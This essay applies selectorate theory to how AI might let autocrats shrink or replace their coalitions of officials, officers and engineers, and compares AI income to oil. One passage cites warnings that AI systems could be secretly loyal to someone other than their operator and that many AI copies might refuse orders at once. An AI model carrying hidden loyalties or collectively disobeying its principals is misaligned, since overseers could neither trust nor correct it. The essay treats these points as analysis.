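Gunitsky's other example is a statement by Russia's digital development minister, Maksut Shadaev, in April 2025. RT's *AI can replace half of Russia’s civil servants* confirms that Shadaev thought AI could replace half of public servants, "possibly even more", though not doctors or teachers. He was giving an opinion at a panel discussion, not announcing a plan. According to www1.ru's *Artificial Intelligence in Public Service* (2025), the government was preparing an experiment with AI in the civil service three months later, but stressed that AI would simplify people's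 work rather than replace them. Both examples show what governments hope to do, not that AI has replaced many officials.

If AI replaced clerks, the ruler would save money but still need as many supporters. In the worked example, a ruler with 10,000 supporters who saved $100 million a year would keep $21 million of it, spend $56 million on public goods and give $22 million to her coalition. Residents other than the clerks who lost their jobs could therefore benefit from cheaper administration.

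They could also lose some protection. Officials sometimes leak documents or carry out harmful orders slowly, and Nagawa (2026) warns in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that AI surveillance could root out those who do. The savings calculation leaves this out because the basic model doesn't include officials who quietly ignore orders.

Provincial governors and other senior officials are harder to replace. Software can process a governor's paperwork, but he may still control the local police and party branch. Software can even give local officials new powers. In 2022, China's covid health codes determined who could travel. During a banking scandal in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to protest, as Anastasopoulos and Lian recount. The national government later had to deal with the resentment such misuse caused.

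### Propagandists and advisers

Marina Ovsyannikova interrupted a Russian state television news broadcast with an anti-war sign soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. An AI presenter would not do that. Gunitsky quotes Margarita Simonyan, head of the Russian state broadcaster RT, as saying that some of its presenters do not exist, need no salary and won't get arrested.

China has also relied on people, many of them government officials, to post distracting comments on social media. The political scientist Molly Roberts told Truex that this work has already largely moved away from manual posting. In the same interview, Jennifer Pan, who studies political communication in China, doubted that AI propaganda will persuade as many people in real life as it does in experiments, because people's attention is limited.

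Presenters and paid commenters rarely belong to the winning coalition. Ovsyannikova embarrassed the Kremlin but had no way to put a rival in power. The owner of a television network might be a member if his support could swing an election or help a coup succeed, but he would keep that power even if AI replaced his presenters.

AI can already do some of an adviser's work, such as analysing a budget or comparing policies, and the UAE's prime minister calls it an "executive partner" that will support decisions. But rulers often appoint a minister for his followers rather than his advice. If he leads a tribe whose support the ruler needs, software can write his briefings but can't persuade the tribe to stay loyal. A ruler who dismisses him because the software gives better advice could lose the tribe's support.

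Ministers also take responsibility. Kupbayeva reports in *We are accountable, they are not* that Rostislav Konyashkin, a vice minister in Kazakhstan, said the country was not considering digital vice ministers because political officials are personally accountable for their decisions. A ruler who lets AI make an unpopular decision has no minister to dismiss for it, so the public may be more likely to blame her.

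A ruler who relies on AI can also face a trade-off between loyalty and competence. Pan told Truex about asking the Chinese model DeepSeek for help with a visit to the Great Wall. When the conversation reached Mao Zedong, the system deleted all of it, including the practical information. Roberts found that DeepSeek would not answer some questions about Chinese legal documents and got others wrong. Pan and Roberts both said that Chinese models perform very well on most tasks, so censorship seems to do little damage to their overall performance. But the models are least reliable on the subjects a ruler would have to ask about to learn why people are angry.

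A ruler also has to trust whoever trained the system. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that AI systems could be secretly loyal to someone else, and they want developers to build systems that refuse to help with coups. The ruler couldn't rely on either kind of system to follow all her orders.

AI systems that disobey could be more dangerous to a ruler than disloyal people. A ruler can win back a wavering officer with money, and other officers may stay loyal if he leaves. She can't bribe an AI, and a thousand copies of it might refuse the same order at once. So an AI that doesn't reliably obey her is a poor substitute for supporters whose loyalty she knows how to buy.

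### Engineers

People have to build, maintain and retrain AI systems. Gunitsky and Schneier call these people digital praetorians, after the Roman guard that protected emperors but came to decide who ruled. They argue that a ruler who automates her state will depend on a smaller and less visible group, whose work is too technical for her to judge.

This brings back the problem of disloyalty that surveillance was supposed to solve. In the earlier example, software keeps a capable minister loyal because it might expose his plot. The engineer who runs the software may not face the same risk, since he can influence what it reports. When Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenaries marched on Moscow in 2023, Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler who got that information through AI would also have to trust the engineers who run it.

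Gunitsky cites Russia as evidence that rulers already value these people. When IT specialists began to leave after February 2022, the government deferred tech workers' conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. It also exempted IT workers from the mobilisation that September. These measures are good evidence that the government needed their work, but not that they could choose who ruled. They were more like the power-station engineer in the first section, whom a ruler pays well to keep the electricity running.

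Companies may soon need fewer engineers. German Gref, the head of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, told a congress on public administration that the bank cut 20% of its engineers in 2025. According to www1.ru (2026), the bank used AI to help select employees for dismissal. Gref said the cuts shocked people inside the company, which has paused them but intends to make more.

The few engineers with access to a ruler's most important systems, however, might be able to help a rival take power. The rival might need them as much as the ruler does, which would weaken the loyalty norm.

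Suppose AI has reduced a ruler's coalition to 100 engineers. If a rival could easily find other engineers, the ruler keeps 73% of the budget, as in the worked example. The table shows how quickly her share falls as the engineers become harder to replace.

| Engineer's chance of keeping his place under a rival | Ruler keeps |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 73% |
| 50% | 53% |
| 90% | 16% |
| 100% | 0% |

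A ruler with 10,000 replaceable supporters keeps 21%, more than she would with 100 engineers whom any rival would almost certainly retain. Coalition size alone therefore does not determine how much a ruler gains from automation.

Gunitsky thinks Russia tried to keep all its IT workers because it couldn't know in advance which few it would need. Having a large pool of trained engineers would also make those few easier to replace, and therefore less secure and more loyal. If AI could do the engineers' work, a ruler would need even fewer of them. One prominent AI researcher Gunitsky spoke to expects AI systems to become fully autonomous soon. Even then, somebody would have to control access to them, and a ruler without technical skills might struggle to do so alone.

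### Foreign suppliers

Most autocracies can't build the most advanced AI systems and will have to rent them from abroad. Gunitsky points out that the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate the UAE's largest AI data centre. Suppliers can withdraw access, and their governments can force them to. In June 2026, according to Gunitsky, a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic shut both models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

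A short AI outage at a licensing office would be a nuisance, but a ruler who relied on a foreign company's systems to command her security forces could lose power if she lost access to those systems during an uprising. Selectorate theory has no obvious place for such a company, because only residents can belong to the selectorate. In practice, the company would be much like a member of her winning coalition, and the government that regulates it might be too.

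A foreign company that supplies the ruler's AI has little reason to be loyal, because her successor will probably need the same service and could keep the company under contract. The ruler may still prefer it to a domestic engineer, since a foreign company is unlikely to want to govern the country. She could also use several suppliers so that no single one could bring her down, though they might all have to obey the same foreign government.

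### When the coalition shrinks

Suppose that 9,500 of the ruler's 10,000 supporters are military officers and 500 are ministers, governors and party leaders. She also employs many clerks, censors, informers and presenters who are outside the coalition. The next table uses the same numbers as the worked example and assumes that the remaining supporters feel secure and that a rival could easily replace them.

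| Whom AI replaces | Coalition size (W) | Ruler keeps | Public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks, censors, informers and presenters | 10,000 | 21% | 56% |
| Privates, while officers keep command | 10,000 | 21% | 56% |
| Officers, with machines that obey only the ruler | 500 | 67% | 4% |
| Officers, with machines that 100 engineers could hand to a rival | 600 | 65% | 5% |

Nearly all the examples from 2025 and 2026 belong in the first row. In these, governments use AI, or plan to use it, for work done by people who could not have replaced the ruler anyway. No example shows a ruler replacing her officers with machines that only she controls, which would shrink W far more.

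In the last row, engineers replace the officers in the coalition, but they are so few that W still falls by 94%. The ruler would therefore still depend on people, as Gunitsky and Schneier argue, but this would do little for everyone else, since public goods would still fall by more than 90%. If the engineers were hard to replace, the ruler would have to give up more of her own share, but much of what she gave up would probably go to the engineers.

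## Would insiders block the automation that makes them dispensable?

A ruler gains most from AI by replacing her officers, who are also the people best placed to stop her. Most of them have good reason to resist, because a deep cut in the coalition creates far more losers than winners. But they have to act together, and some may expect to be among the winners.

### What each member stands to lose

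The table shows how well off a coalition member is each year in the worked example, which has a budget of 1,000,000. A member who loses his place still benefits from public goods but receives no private goods.

| Coalition size (W) | Utility from public goods | Utility from private goods | Member's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 | 51.2 | 53.7 |
| 2,000 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 25.8 |
| 10,000 | 23.8 | 4.7 | 28.5 |
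| 500,000 | 31.5 | 0.1 | 31.6 |

Suppose a ruler with 2,000 supporters plans to automate the work of 1,900 of them. A member who is certain to stay would more than double his utility, from 25.8 to 53.7. If she chooses the survivors at random, though, each member has only a 5% chance of staying. He can count on the public goods and has one chance in twenty of the private ones, so he expects

2.56 + 0.05 × 51.16 = 5.1

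That is a fifth of what he has now, so he should resist.

He would welcome the cut only if he thought his chance of surviving it was above about 45%. There are 100 places, so at most about 220 of the 2,000 members can have a chance that good. More may believe they do, because people who have done well under a ruler could easily overestimate how much she needs them. Each member who makes that mistake leaves one fewer to oppose the cut.

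In a coalition of 10,000 supporters, even members guaranteed a place may oppose automation. If the coalition is cut to 2,000, a remaining member's total benefit falls from 28.5 to 25.8, because he loses more in public goods than he gains in pay. He comes out ahead only if the coalition shrinks to fewer than about 680 people. A ruler who automates only part of the way therefore gives everyone in her coalition a reason to object, but she can win over the people she keeps if she cuts the coalition below that size.

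In the earlier example, the coalition has 9,500 officers and 500 civilian leaders. If machines that obey only the ruler replace all the officers, each officer's payoff falls from 28.5 to 6.1, but each civilian's rises to 30.4. The civilians would have a small reason to help her against the army. Helping her would be risky, though, because only the officers could stop her from replacing the civilians next.

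### When insiders strike first

*Coups* (2025), which extends selectorate theory, identifies three structural conditions that make a coup likely. One is that the coalition is close to the size at which its members are worst off. The paper places that size among small and intermediate coalitions, and in the worked example it is about 2,000. A ruler who starts with 10,000 supporters and replaces a few hundred at a time would have to pass through that size to reach 100. She could avoid it by replacing nearly everyone at once, but the machines would have to be ready to take over the same day.

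Insiders can also rebel when they are doing well. In *Three Roads to a Coup*, Smith uses formal models to distinguish three motives. Elites may remove a leader to head off a revolution that would cost them their privileges. They may also do it because the leader pays them too little, or because the leader pays them unusually well, which in one of the models is a sign that a purge is coming. Using corruption as a measure of what supporters receive, Smith finds that coups are most likely when protest is high and rising, and when supporters get either less or more than economic and political conditions would predict.

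The last result is the most relevant to automation, but it has another possible explanation. A leader who hears rumours of a plot may raise her officers' pay to stop it. In that case, high pay would come before coups even if nobody feared a purge.

If Smith is right, a ruler who plans to automate has a problem with timing. An earlier calculation showed that spending 97% of her budget could keep 10,000 supporters loyal for one last year before she replaced them, provided any rival would automate too. But if she had kept her plans secret, a sudden rise in pay could reveal them.

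Robert Mugabe's fall in Zimbabwe shows insiders acting to protect their positions. He ruled for 37 years and kept the loyalty of the army and the elite while the economy collapsed. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith attribute his removal to his failing health and the fear that his wife would succeed him. His supporters had tolerated the collapse because it hurt mainly other people, but a new ruler with her own favourites threatened them directly.

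### Rulers who expect a coup

If insiders look ready to resist, a leader may respond by shrinking the coalition, which is the outcome they fear. In the 2022 study of institutional change by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, leaders tended to narrow their coalitions when the estimated risk of a coup was high. The study used about 7,300 yearly observations from 162 countries and counted failed coups as well as successful ones.

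In the study's simplest test, a rise of 10 percentage points in the estimated risk of a coup was associated with a fall of about 0.04 in W, the size of the coalition on a scale from 0 to 1, over three years. The same rise in the risk of revolution was associated with an increase of about 0.014. When the effect of coup risk was allowed to vary with coalition size, it was concentrated in the middle of the scale, with an implied fall of about 0.04 where W starts at 0.5 and almost none where it starts at 0.1. Rulers with the narrowest institutions had little left to narrow, at least on this measure. The evidence is therefore strongest for semi-open regimes and limited for closed dictatorships, where a ruler would probably find it easiest to automate her army.

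The estimates of risk are also rough. Apart from lasting differences between countries, the regressions behind them explained less than 10% of the variation in coups, revolutions and changes of leader. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expected this because they think leaders prevent the coups they can see coming. They may be right, but a model that left out the main causes of coups would do just as badly. The estimates also depend on factors such as protest and the leader's age and health, which might lead a government to change its rules for reasons other than the risk itself.

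Among leaders who kept power, institutions changed much more when the risk of losing office was high, but there was no clear link among those who fell. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith suggest that leaders who failed to change their institutions were the ones who lost office. But they measured institutions up to two years later, when a successor was already in charge, so it is hard to know what the fallen leader had tried to do.

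If leaders do respond to coup threats in this way, officers who want to stop automation have to be careful about how they object. A ruler who hears her generals complain about drones learns that they know drones could replace them, and she may buy the drones sooner.

### Why resistance may fail

A ruler could replace 1,900 of her 2,000 coalition members without announcing the whole plan, by automating the work of 100 at a time and always making clear who is next. When the first hundred go, the other 1,900 are almost as well off as before. After that, each cut makes the remaining members better off, and the last one, from 200 to 100, raises their welfare from 40.6 to 53.7. A member who looks only one step ahead has no reason to object until his own turn comes, when most of the people who could have helped him have gone.

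A member who looks further ahead would see that he has a 5% chance of lasting to the end and should resist the first cut, even though that cut does not harm him. But he would have to persuade colleagues to risk their lives over a cut that has not harmed any of them either. The ruler can also say that she will stop after the first hundred, and they cannot know whether she means it.

Even if all members see the danger, each may leave the fighting to others. Suppose a coup that would save everyone's place has a 60% chance of success, and one more officer would raise that to 61%. He expects 25.8 if the coup succeeds and 5.1 if the automation goes ahead, so raising the chance by one point gains him about 0.2. But if he joins and the coup fails, he could lose the 5.1 as well. With a 39% chance of failure, that is an expected loss of about 2.0, ten times the gain. He is better off staying out unless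 he can raise the chance of success by about eight points, which the commander of the capital's garrison might manage but most officers could not.

In the model by Boix and Svolik, this problem does not arise, because a rival rewards only the allies who rebel. Blocking automation, however, saves the posts of insiders who did not take part as well as those who did. The plotters could promise the best posts to people who join, or threaten to purge those who don't. Either would help recruit officers, but it would also make the plotters look more like the ruler they want to remove.

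Some ruling coalitions are strong enough to resist a dictator's power grab but don't. *Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026) treats this as a collective action problem. Divided interests can also prevent resistance, as in Karimov's Uzbekistan, and automation would create new divisions by making some insiders dispensable years before others.

A failed attempt to block automation can leave insiders worse off than doing nothing. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin find in *The Rush To Personalize* that dictators concentrate power quickly after surviving a coup. Insiders who survive a failed revolt might therefore face a ruler with fewer rivals and a better excuse to replace them.

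Insiders would have the best chance of blocking automation if they resisted early. Koga (2013), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, models a ruler's decision to remove powerful insiders. Removing them is dangerous at first because it may provoke an immediate coup, but it makes her safer later because those who remain are less able to punish her. Machines could help her survive the dangerous period. Rulers have long built parallel security forces to protect themselves from their own armies, and a ruler could set up an automated force in the same way while leaving every general in his post. The generals would lose their hold over her once that force could defeat them, which might be years before she dismissed anyone, so if they waited for dismissals before resisting, they would probably be too late.

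### Officials against Zero Trust

China's Zero Trust system, which monitored officials rather than replacing them, is the best-documented case of officials resisting AI that threatened them. Chen described it in *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (*South China Morning Post*, February 2019). The Chinese Academy of Sciences built the system with the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies. It could search more than 150 protected government databases and map officials' relationships with family and friends. If an official's savings jumped, or a relative bid for a government contract, it estimated the chance of corruption and alerted the authorities when the estimate was high enough.

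The system had caught 8,721 officials since 2012. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment.

Its designers tried it in only 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country's administrative areas, most of them poor and far from the centres of power. One researcher told Chen that this was meant to avoid large-scale resistance from officials, especially the most powerful. Officials in the trial areas still resisted. A disciplinary official in Xiushui county said that no government officials there were willing to hand over data, though they usually did so "with a bit of pressure". Others asked what law allowed a machine to read sensitive databases. According to the researchers, Mayang county, Li county and the city of Huaihua had switched the system off. An official in Ningxiang, one of the few places still using it, said his agency was under enormous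 pressure.

Gunitsky writes that local governments began rolling the system back in 2019, probably because it worked too well for them. Chen's report supports the account of pressure from officials but suggests an earlier date, because several places had dropped the system by the beginning of that February. The motive is less certain, because the claim that local governments were uncomfortable with the technology comes from unnamed researchers who had worked on it, and none of the local authorities answered requests for comment. The system was also poor at explaining why it had flagged someone, and human investigators had to check its results.

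The system needed these officials' data and cooperation, and they could withhold both without threatening a coup. This functional dependence gave even county officials with no say over who rules China some power to obstruct it. A ruler who wants to automate a ministry will usually need its staff to explain how the work is done, and they could be just as unhelpful. Their leverage would last only until the AI had learned enough to do without them.

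Zero Trust is weaker evidence about what generals could do. Local governments could switch it off themselves, and nothing in Chen's report suggests that Xi Jinping fought to keep it. He hardly depended on it, since its 8,721 cases were a very small part of a campaign that had disciplined more than 1.4 million party members and government employees since 2012. A ruler might give way over a pilot project in Hunan and still insist on machines that guarded her against a coup.

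The resistance did not last, either. *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (Kam, 2025) describes a new Chinese campaign against corruption that uses tools such as DeepSeek. In January 2025, investigators in Zhejiang province detained an administrator of state-owned assets after AI flagged possible misconduct in several public tenders (The Standard, *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*). A year later, the Party's top disciplinary body called for a wider digital system for supervising officials (Yang, 2026, *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft*). Disciplinary agencies are building data centres and platforms to monitor how officials use their powers.

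Investigators have also used the newer methods on people far more senior than the county officials who faced Zero Trust. Yang gives the example of a former general manager of China National Offshore Oil Corporation, whom a court sentenced in August 2025 to 14 years in prison for bribery. Investigators traced his partners by comparing decades of work records with business relationships and project documents. The case shows that rank no longer keeps an official's records out of the search, but it does not show that software can pick out a powerful suspect by itself, because he was already under investigation.

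## What if a ruler's income no longer depends on people's work?

China's county officials could obstruct Zero Trust because the system needed their data. Most people in a dictatorship have no such data to withhold and no say over who rules, but the ruler taxes what they produce. This gives even a ruler with very few supporters a reason to pay for schools and clinics. If AI did most of the work, she would lose that reason.

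### Public goods that pay for themselves

The worked example assumed a fixed budget. In their 2008 model, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith let the ruler's income depend on what she provides:

revenue = R + N × r × φ(g)

R is free resources, meaning income that needs little work from the population, such as oil revenue or foreign aid. N is the number of taxpayers, r is the tax rate, and φ(g) is what each person produces when the ruler provides g units of public goods. People produce more when they are healthy and educated and have good roads, but each additional unit of public goods adds less than the one before.

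In their numerical example, φ(g) = √g, there are 10,000 taxpayers, the tax rate is 0.5 and a unit of public goods costs 200. Suppose the ruler needs nobody's support and wants only money. After paying for public goods, she has

R + 5,000√g − 200g

One more unit of public goods brings in another 2,500/√g in tax and costs 200. The ruler stops when the two are equal, which gives √g = 12.5 and g = 156. She provides public goods purely for profit, spending 31,250 on them and collecting 62,500 in tax. Mulligan and Tsui (2008) likewise argue in *Political Entry, Public Policies, and the Economy* that limits on a ruler's ability to tax can produce policies in the public interest even where nobody can challenge her.

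If machines take over much of the work and people contribute half as much to output, one more unit of public goods brings in only 1,250/√g, so she stops at √g = 6.25, or g = 39. Public goods fall by three quarters because √g halves along with people's contribution. If people contribute nothing, every unit is a loss and she provides none. Public goods would fall even without the square root, which affects only the size of the drop.

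R does not affect any of these amounts. If she discovers oil and people keep working as before, she still provides 156 units, because schools and roads bring in as much tax as before. AI could be worse for people than oil, because it might both give her a new source of income and make their work worth less.

Most rulers need some supporters, who want public goods for themselves. The table extends the example to coalitions of different sizes in a selectorate of 10,000, leaving out revolts. It compares a ruler who taxes people's work with one who gets the same income from machines, whose output doesn't depend on public goods.

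| Coalition size (W) | Public goods, taxing people | Public goods, machine income | Ruler keeps, taxing people | Ruler keeps, machine income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 156 | 0 | 51% | 100% |
| 100 | 286 | 52 | 24% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 510 | 359 | 7% | 24% |
| 5,000 | 611 | 577 | 1% | 4% |

The source of a ruler's income matters most when few people can remove her. With 100 supporters, she cuts public goods by more than 80% once her income no longer depends on people's work, although neither the amount of that income nor her coalition has changed. With 5,000 supporters, she cuts them by only 6%, because half the selectorate wants roads and clinics and she has to provide them wherever the money comes from.

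*AI and the Economy* (2026) argues more hopefully that AI will expand the economy and the tax base, so governments could pay for more and better public goods without raising tax rates. Governments could do this, but the ruler with 100 supporters would need about five and a half times her old income before she would choose to provide as much as she used to. If she had no supporters, no income would be large enough unless she cared about people for some other reason, which the next section discusses.

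### Concessions or suppression

People outside the coalition can still rebel, and a ruler who fears this either provides more public goods or cuts them to make organising harder. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's example, a revolt has a 13% chance of success when the ruler provides 156 units of public goods, 50% at 270 and 96% at 465.

With 100 supporters and an income from taxes, the ruler would like to provide 286 units of public goods. At that level people would rebel, because their expected gain of about 9.4 exceeds the cost of rebelling, which is 7. She prevents this by cutting public goods to about 233 units. With machine income, she provides only 52 units even without a threat of revolt. People would then gain much more from a successful revolt, but its chance of success would be less than 3%, so their expected gain is only about 0.7 and they don't rebel.

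A ruler who depends on taxes could also cut public goods to 52, but that would leave her with about 7,800 a year instead of about 21,000. She would not face this loss if her income came from machines.

Oil money affects this choice even if people remain productive. A ruler with a small coalition keeps most of it or passes it to her supporters, so everyone else has more to gain by overthrowing her. She then has to restrict public goods further to stop them. Smith's *The Perils of Unearned Income* (2008) formally proves how rulers respond to revolts and explains why people work more when public goods are better.

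Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested these predictions on 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. They counted a ruler as under growing threat if demonstrations, riots, strikes, assassination attempts and revolutions had become more common over five years. Among threatened rulers with the smallest coalitions, extra oil or aid income worth 10% of GDP was associated with a fall of about a fifth of a standard deviation, five years later, in the public goods that help people organise. They found no significant effect in large coalitions.

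In a larger sample of 134 countries from 1962 to 1999, the same amount of oil was associated with a drop of about 0.02 in coalition size, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. When rulers were threatened, foreign aid was associated with democratisation, but only where the coalition was already fairly large.

The theory predicts that oil should make no difference to these public goods when the threat of revolt is falling, but its estimated effect was slightly larger in those cases. The measures also overlap, because general strikes count both as a sign of threat and as a sign that people are free to assemble. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith got similar results using ratings of civil liberties alone, so the link between oil and lost freedom looks more secure than their explanation for it.

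Free resources may also help rulers survive. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* (2010), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate that non-tax revenue worth 10% of GDP cuts the risk of losing office by about half for leaders with the smallest coalitions. For oil alone, the estimated reduction is about 20%, with weaker statistical support, and neither oil nor aid has a clear effect when the test includes both. They find no measurable benefit for leaders with large coalitions.

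The same study gives better evidence that rulers use oil to resist revolts. When Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared each country with itself over time, oil alone no longer predicted a smaller coalition, but it still did when protest was growing, as the theory implies. They mention Benin and Zambia, which democratised after international lenders withdrew support in a crisis, and Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire, where French money helped the governments avoid reform.

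### How strong is the resource curse?

The resource curse is the claim that natural wealth harms a country's politics or economy. Ross (2015) reviews hundreds of studies in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and concludes that oil helps authoritarian governments last, increases some kinds of corruption and makes civil war more likely in low- and middle-income countries. One analysis he cites combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil has a robust negative effect on democracy. Between 1960 and 2008, no dictatorship with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became a democracy.

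The main challenge comes from Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who found in data going back to 1800 that changes in a country's oil income did not lead to changes in democracy. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that short-term changes are the wrong thing to test, since a ruler may need years of high income to build a system for distributing it. They also argued that oil started to protect dictators only after the 1970s, when developing countries nationalised their oil industries. Before that, foreign companies took much of the profit.

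Dictatorships with and without oil were equally likely to democratise between 1960 and 1979, but afterwards those without oil were almost three times as likely to do so. Reverse causation is unlikely to explain this pattern, because companies explore and drill less in badly governed countries.

But it is less clear why oil has this effect. If any income that needs little labour were enough, other minerals should protect dictators too, but Ross finds that only petroleum is consistently linked to less democracy. A common explanation is that people who pay little tax ask less of their government. In an experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers, the taxation group monitored officials more closely, while the windfall group did not. Unlike selectorate theory, this explanation allows the ruler to spend generously on the public to keep it quiet.

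When rulers live off resource income, the results for their people can differ widely. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and were each ruled by one autocrat for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog think Oman's rulers built a welfare state because they feared revolt.

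Oman doesn't fit the theory well. The theory predicts that a threatened ruler with oil and a small coalition will suppress people rather than help them, but a ruler can do both by building hospitals while restricting the press. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that health measures depended much less on free resources than political freedoms did. Oman also contradicts the claim in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The paper uses the resource curse to argue for taxing AI early.

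Windfalls can help democratic politicians too. Ross describes seven studies of regions or towns within democracies and partial democracies, and all seven found that windfalls helped local incumbents stay in office. In Brazil, when one kind of federal transfer rose by 10%, the corruption that auditors found went up by 10 to 12 percentage points. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found no such advantage for national leaders with large coalitions, perhaps because courts, newspapers and rival parties watch national governments more closely than local ones.

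### Growth without a free press

Few rulers have enough oil to stop caring about the rest of the economy. They can still allow the public goods that businesses need and restrict the ones that opponents need. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2005), in *Development and Democracy*, call the second kind coordination goods and list four:

- political rights, such as free speech and peaceful protest;
- broader human rights, such as freedom from arbitrary arrest and freedom to travel;
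- a diverse and largely unregulated press;
- accessible higher education.

Roads, primary schools and health care also help people organise to some extent, but cutting them does much more damage to the economy. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs point out that Fidel Castro took little political risk by improving Cuba's health care.

A study of about 150 countries between 1970 and 1999 found that a free press and civil liberties reduced an autocratic government's chance of surviving another year by about 15% to 20%. Other public goods either made no difference or helped it survive. Autocrats also restricted coordination goods such as these much more consistently than other public goods. Except at the highest incomes, countries could sustain growth while restricting coordination goods, and governments that did both were more likely to survive, at least for the next five to ten years.

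The survival estimate may exaggerate the danger of a free press, because a government that is already losing power may be unable to control newspapers. In their 2010 study, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that each step towards a free press, on a three-point scale, raised protest in the smallest coalitions by slightly more than a serious earthquake did. Governments can't choose when earthquakes happen, so the comparison is useful for judging the size of the effect, but the press's effect on protest could still be exaggerated for the same reason.

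China fits most of the argument. When Bueno de Mesquita and Downs were writing, China was blocking Google's English-language news service, making Microsoft censor words such as "freedom" in its blogging software, and running a special internet police unit. Two decades later, China's economy is several times larger and the Communist Party still rules.

Higher education is the exception. Students led the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, so the Chinese Communist Party had good reason to fear universities. Yet annual admissions rose from about one million in 1998 to about six million in 2008. The growing economy needed graduates, and the Party controlled what educated people could publish and whom they could organise with instead of limiting admissions.

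Singapore made a similar choice, though it is richer than China and its political system is less closed. It has excellent universities, one of the world's highest incomes per person and almost no natural resources, but the government requires permits for newspapers and most protests. The People's Action Party has governed since 1959. This suggests that even very rich countries can restrict some coordination goods without harming growth much. But the party also has to win elections, and it won about two thirds of the vote in 2025, so it may provide good public services more because it needs a large coalition than because it needs skilled workers.

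In both countries, the government restricted the press and protest but expanded universities. Higher education therefore seems to be the coordination good that a growing economy makes hardest to restrict, and AI could change that.

### Would rulers still need educated people?

If AI could do the work of engineers, accountants and doctors, closing a university would no longer cost the ruler much tax revenue. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states would then have less reason to develop people's skills or to create conditions in which people can innovate. Today, a government that shuts down the internet during protests also stops card payments, deliveries and office work. If machines ran the economy on their own network, the government could disconnect everyone else and lose very little.

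Economic growth might also stop creating opponents for the ruler. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs found that growth tends to help autocrats survive in the short term, but they think it can threaten them in the long term because it gives more people the time, education and money to take part in politics. If most of the gains from AI went to the state and a few companies, a ruler could have a rich economy without the large middle class that has often demanded a say in government.

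A ruler who closes universities still has to govern people who have already graduated, and if they have lost their jobs to AI, they have more time and more reason to protest. The most dangerous period for the ruler may therefore come early, when people have already lost income but can still organise. After that, the risk depends partly on who controls AI. People could use it to learn and plan outside universities, though probably not if they can only use censored models.

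Rulers may want educated citizens for reasons other than tax. Saudi Arabia's government gets most of its income from oil, but it has paid for well over 100,000 people to study abroad since 2005, partly to prepare for a future with less oil. A ruler who expected her AI income to last would have less reason to prepare for its end.

### How far AI income resembles oil

Drago and Laine develop the comparison with oil most fully in their essays. They argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people earn them money or can affect their hold on power. Once AI earns the money, the first reason disappears, a problem they call the intelligence curse. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first, then to replace increasingly senior workers.

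Drago and Laine think this would be worse than the resource curse. People still have to pump, guard and tax oil, whereas AI could eventually do all of that work itself and would not run out. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. A rising share of corporate tax would be an ambiguous warning, since companies that employ people pay it too.

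The revenue equation supports part of Drago and Laine's argument. Oil only adds free resources, while AI could also reduce the value of people's work. That would remove a reason for providing public goods, which most oil states still have to some degree. But the earlier table shows that this leads to neglect mainly where the coalition is small. Drago and Laine accept something close to this when they discuss Norway, and one of their remedies is to strengthen democratic institutions. The section on democracies considers whether voters would keep their leverage if they paid little tax.

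The comparison with oil works less well for a ruler who rents AI from abroad. Oil did little to protect dictators as long as foreign companies took the profits, and most autocracies would now be in a similar position with AI. A ruler can nationalise an oil field, but if she seizes a data centre, she still needs new chips and better models from its former owners. The profits and much of the control may therefore go to the suppliers' home countries.

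Income from AI also depends on having something scarce to sell. If many companies offer equally good models, competition will push prices down and leave little profit to tax. An AI company can also move some of its business to a country with lower taxes, whereas an oil field can't be moved.

Somebody also has to buy what AI produces. An oil exporter can sell to foreigners even if its people are poor, and a country with competitive AI could do the same. But if people in every country lost their wages, there would be fewer customers abroad. Drago and Laine reply that companies, governments and the very rich could trade among themselves in land, energy, chips and robots. That is possible, but tax revenue would then depend on a few large buyers, who could demand favours from the ruler much as coalition members do.

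AI companies also need some public goods, particularly reliable electricity, security and courts that enforce contracts. A ruler whose income came from AI would have reason to provide these, and other people would benefit where they shared the power grid or courts. They would benefit much less from a data centre with its own power station and guards, just as an oil company's private road to the port does little for local villagers. The skilled staff who run the systems would still need training, but there may be so few of them that the ruler could educate them separately or hire them from abroad.

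Institutions seem to explain much of why some countries with great natural wealth have been governed well and others badly. In *The Quality of Political Institutions and the Curse of Natural Resources*, Cabrales and Hauk find that more resources go with less education and skill in countries with bad institutions, but with more in countries with good ones. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each resident.

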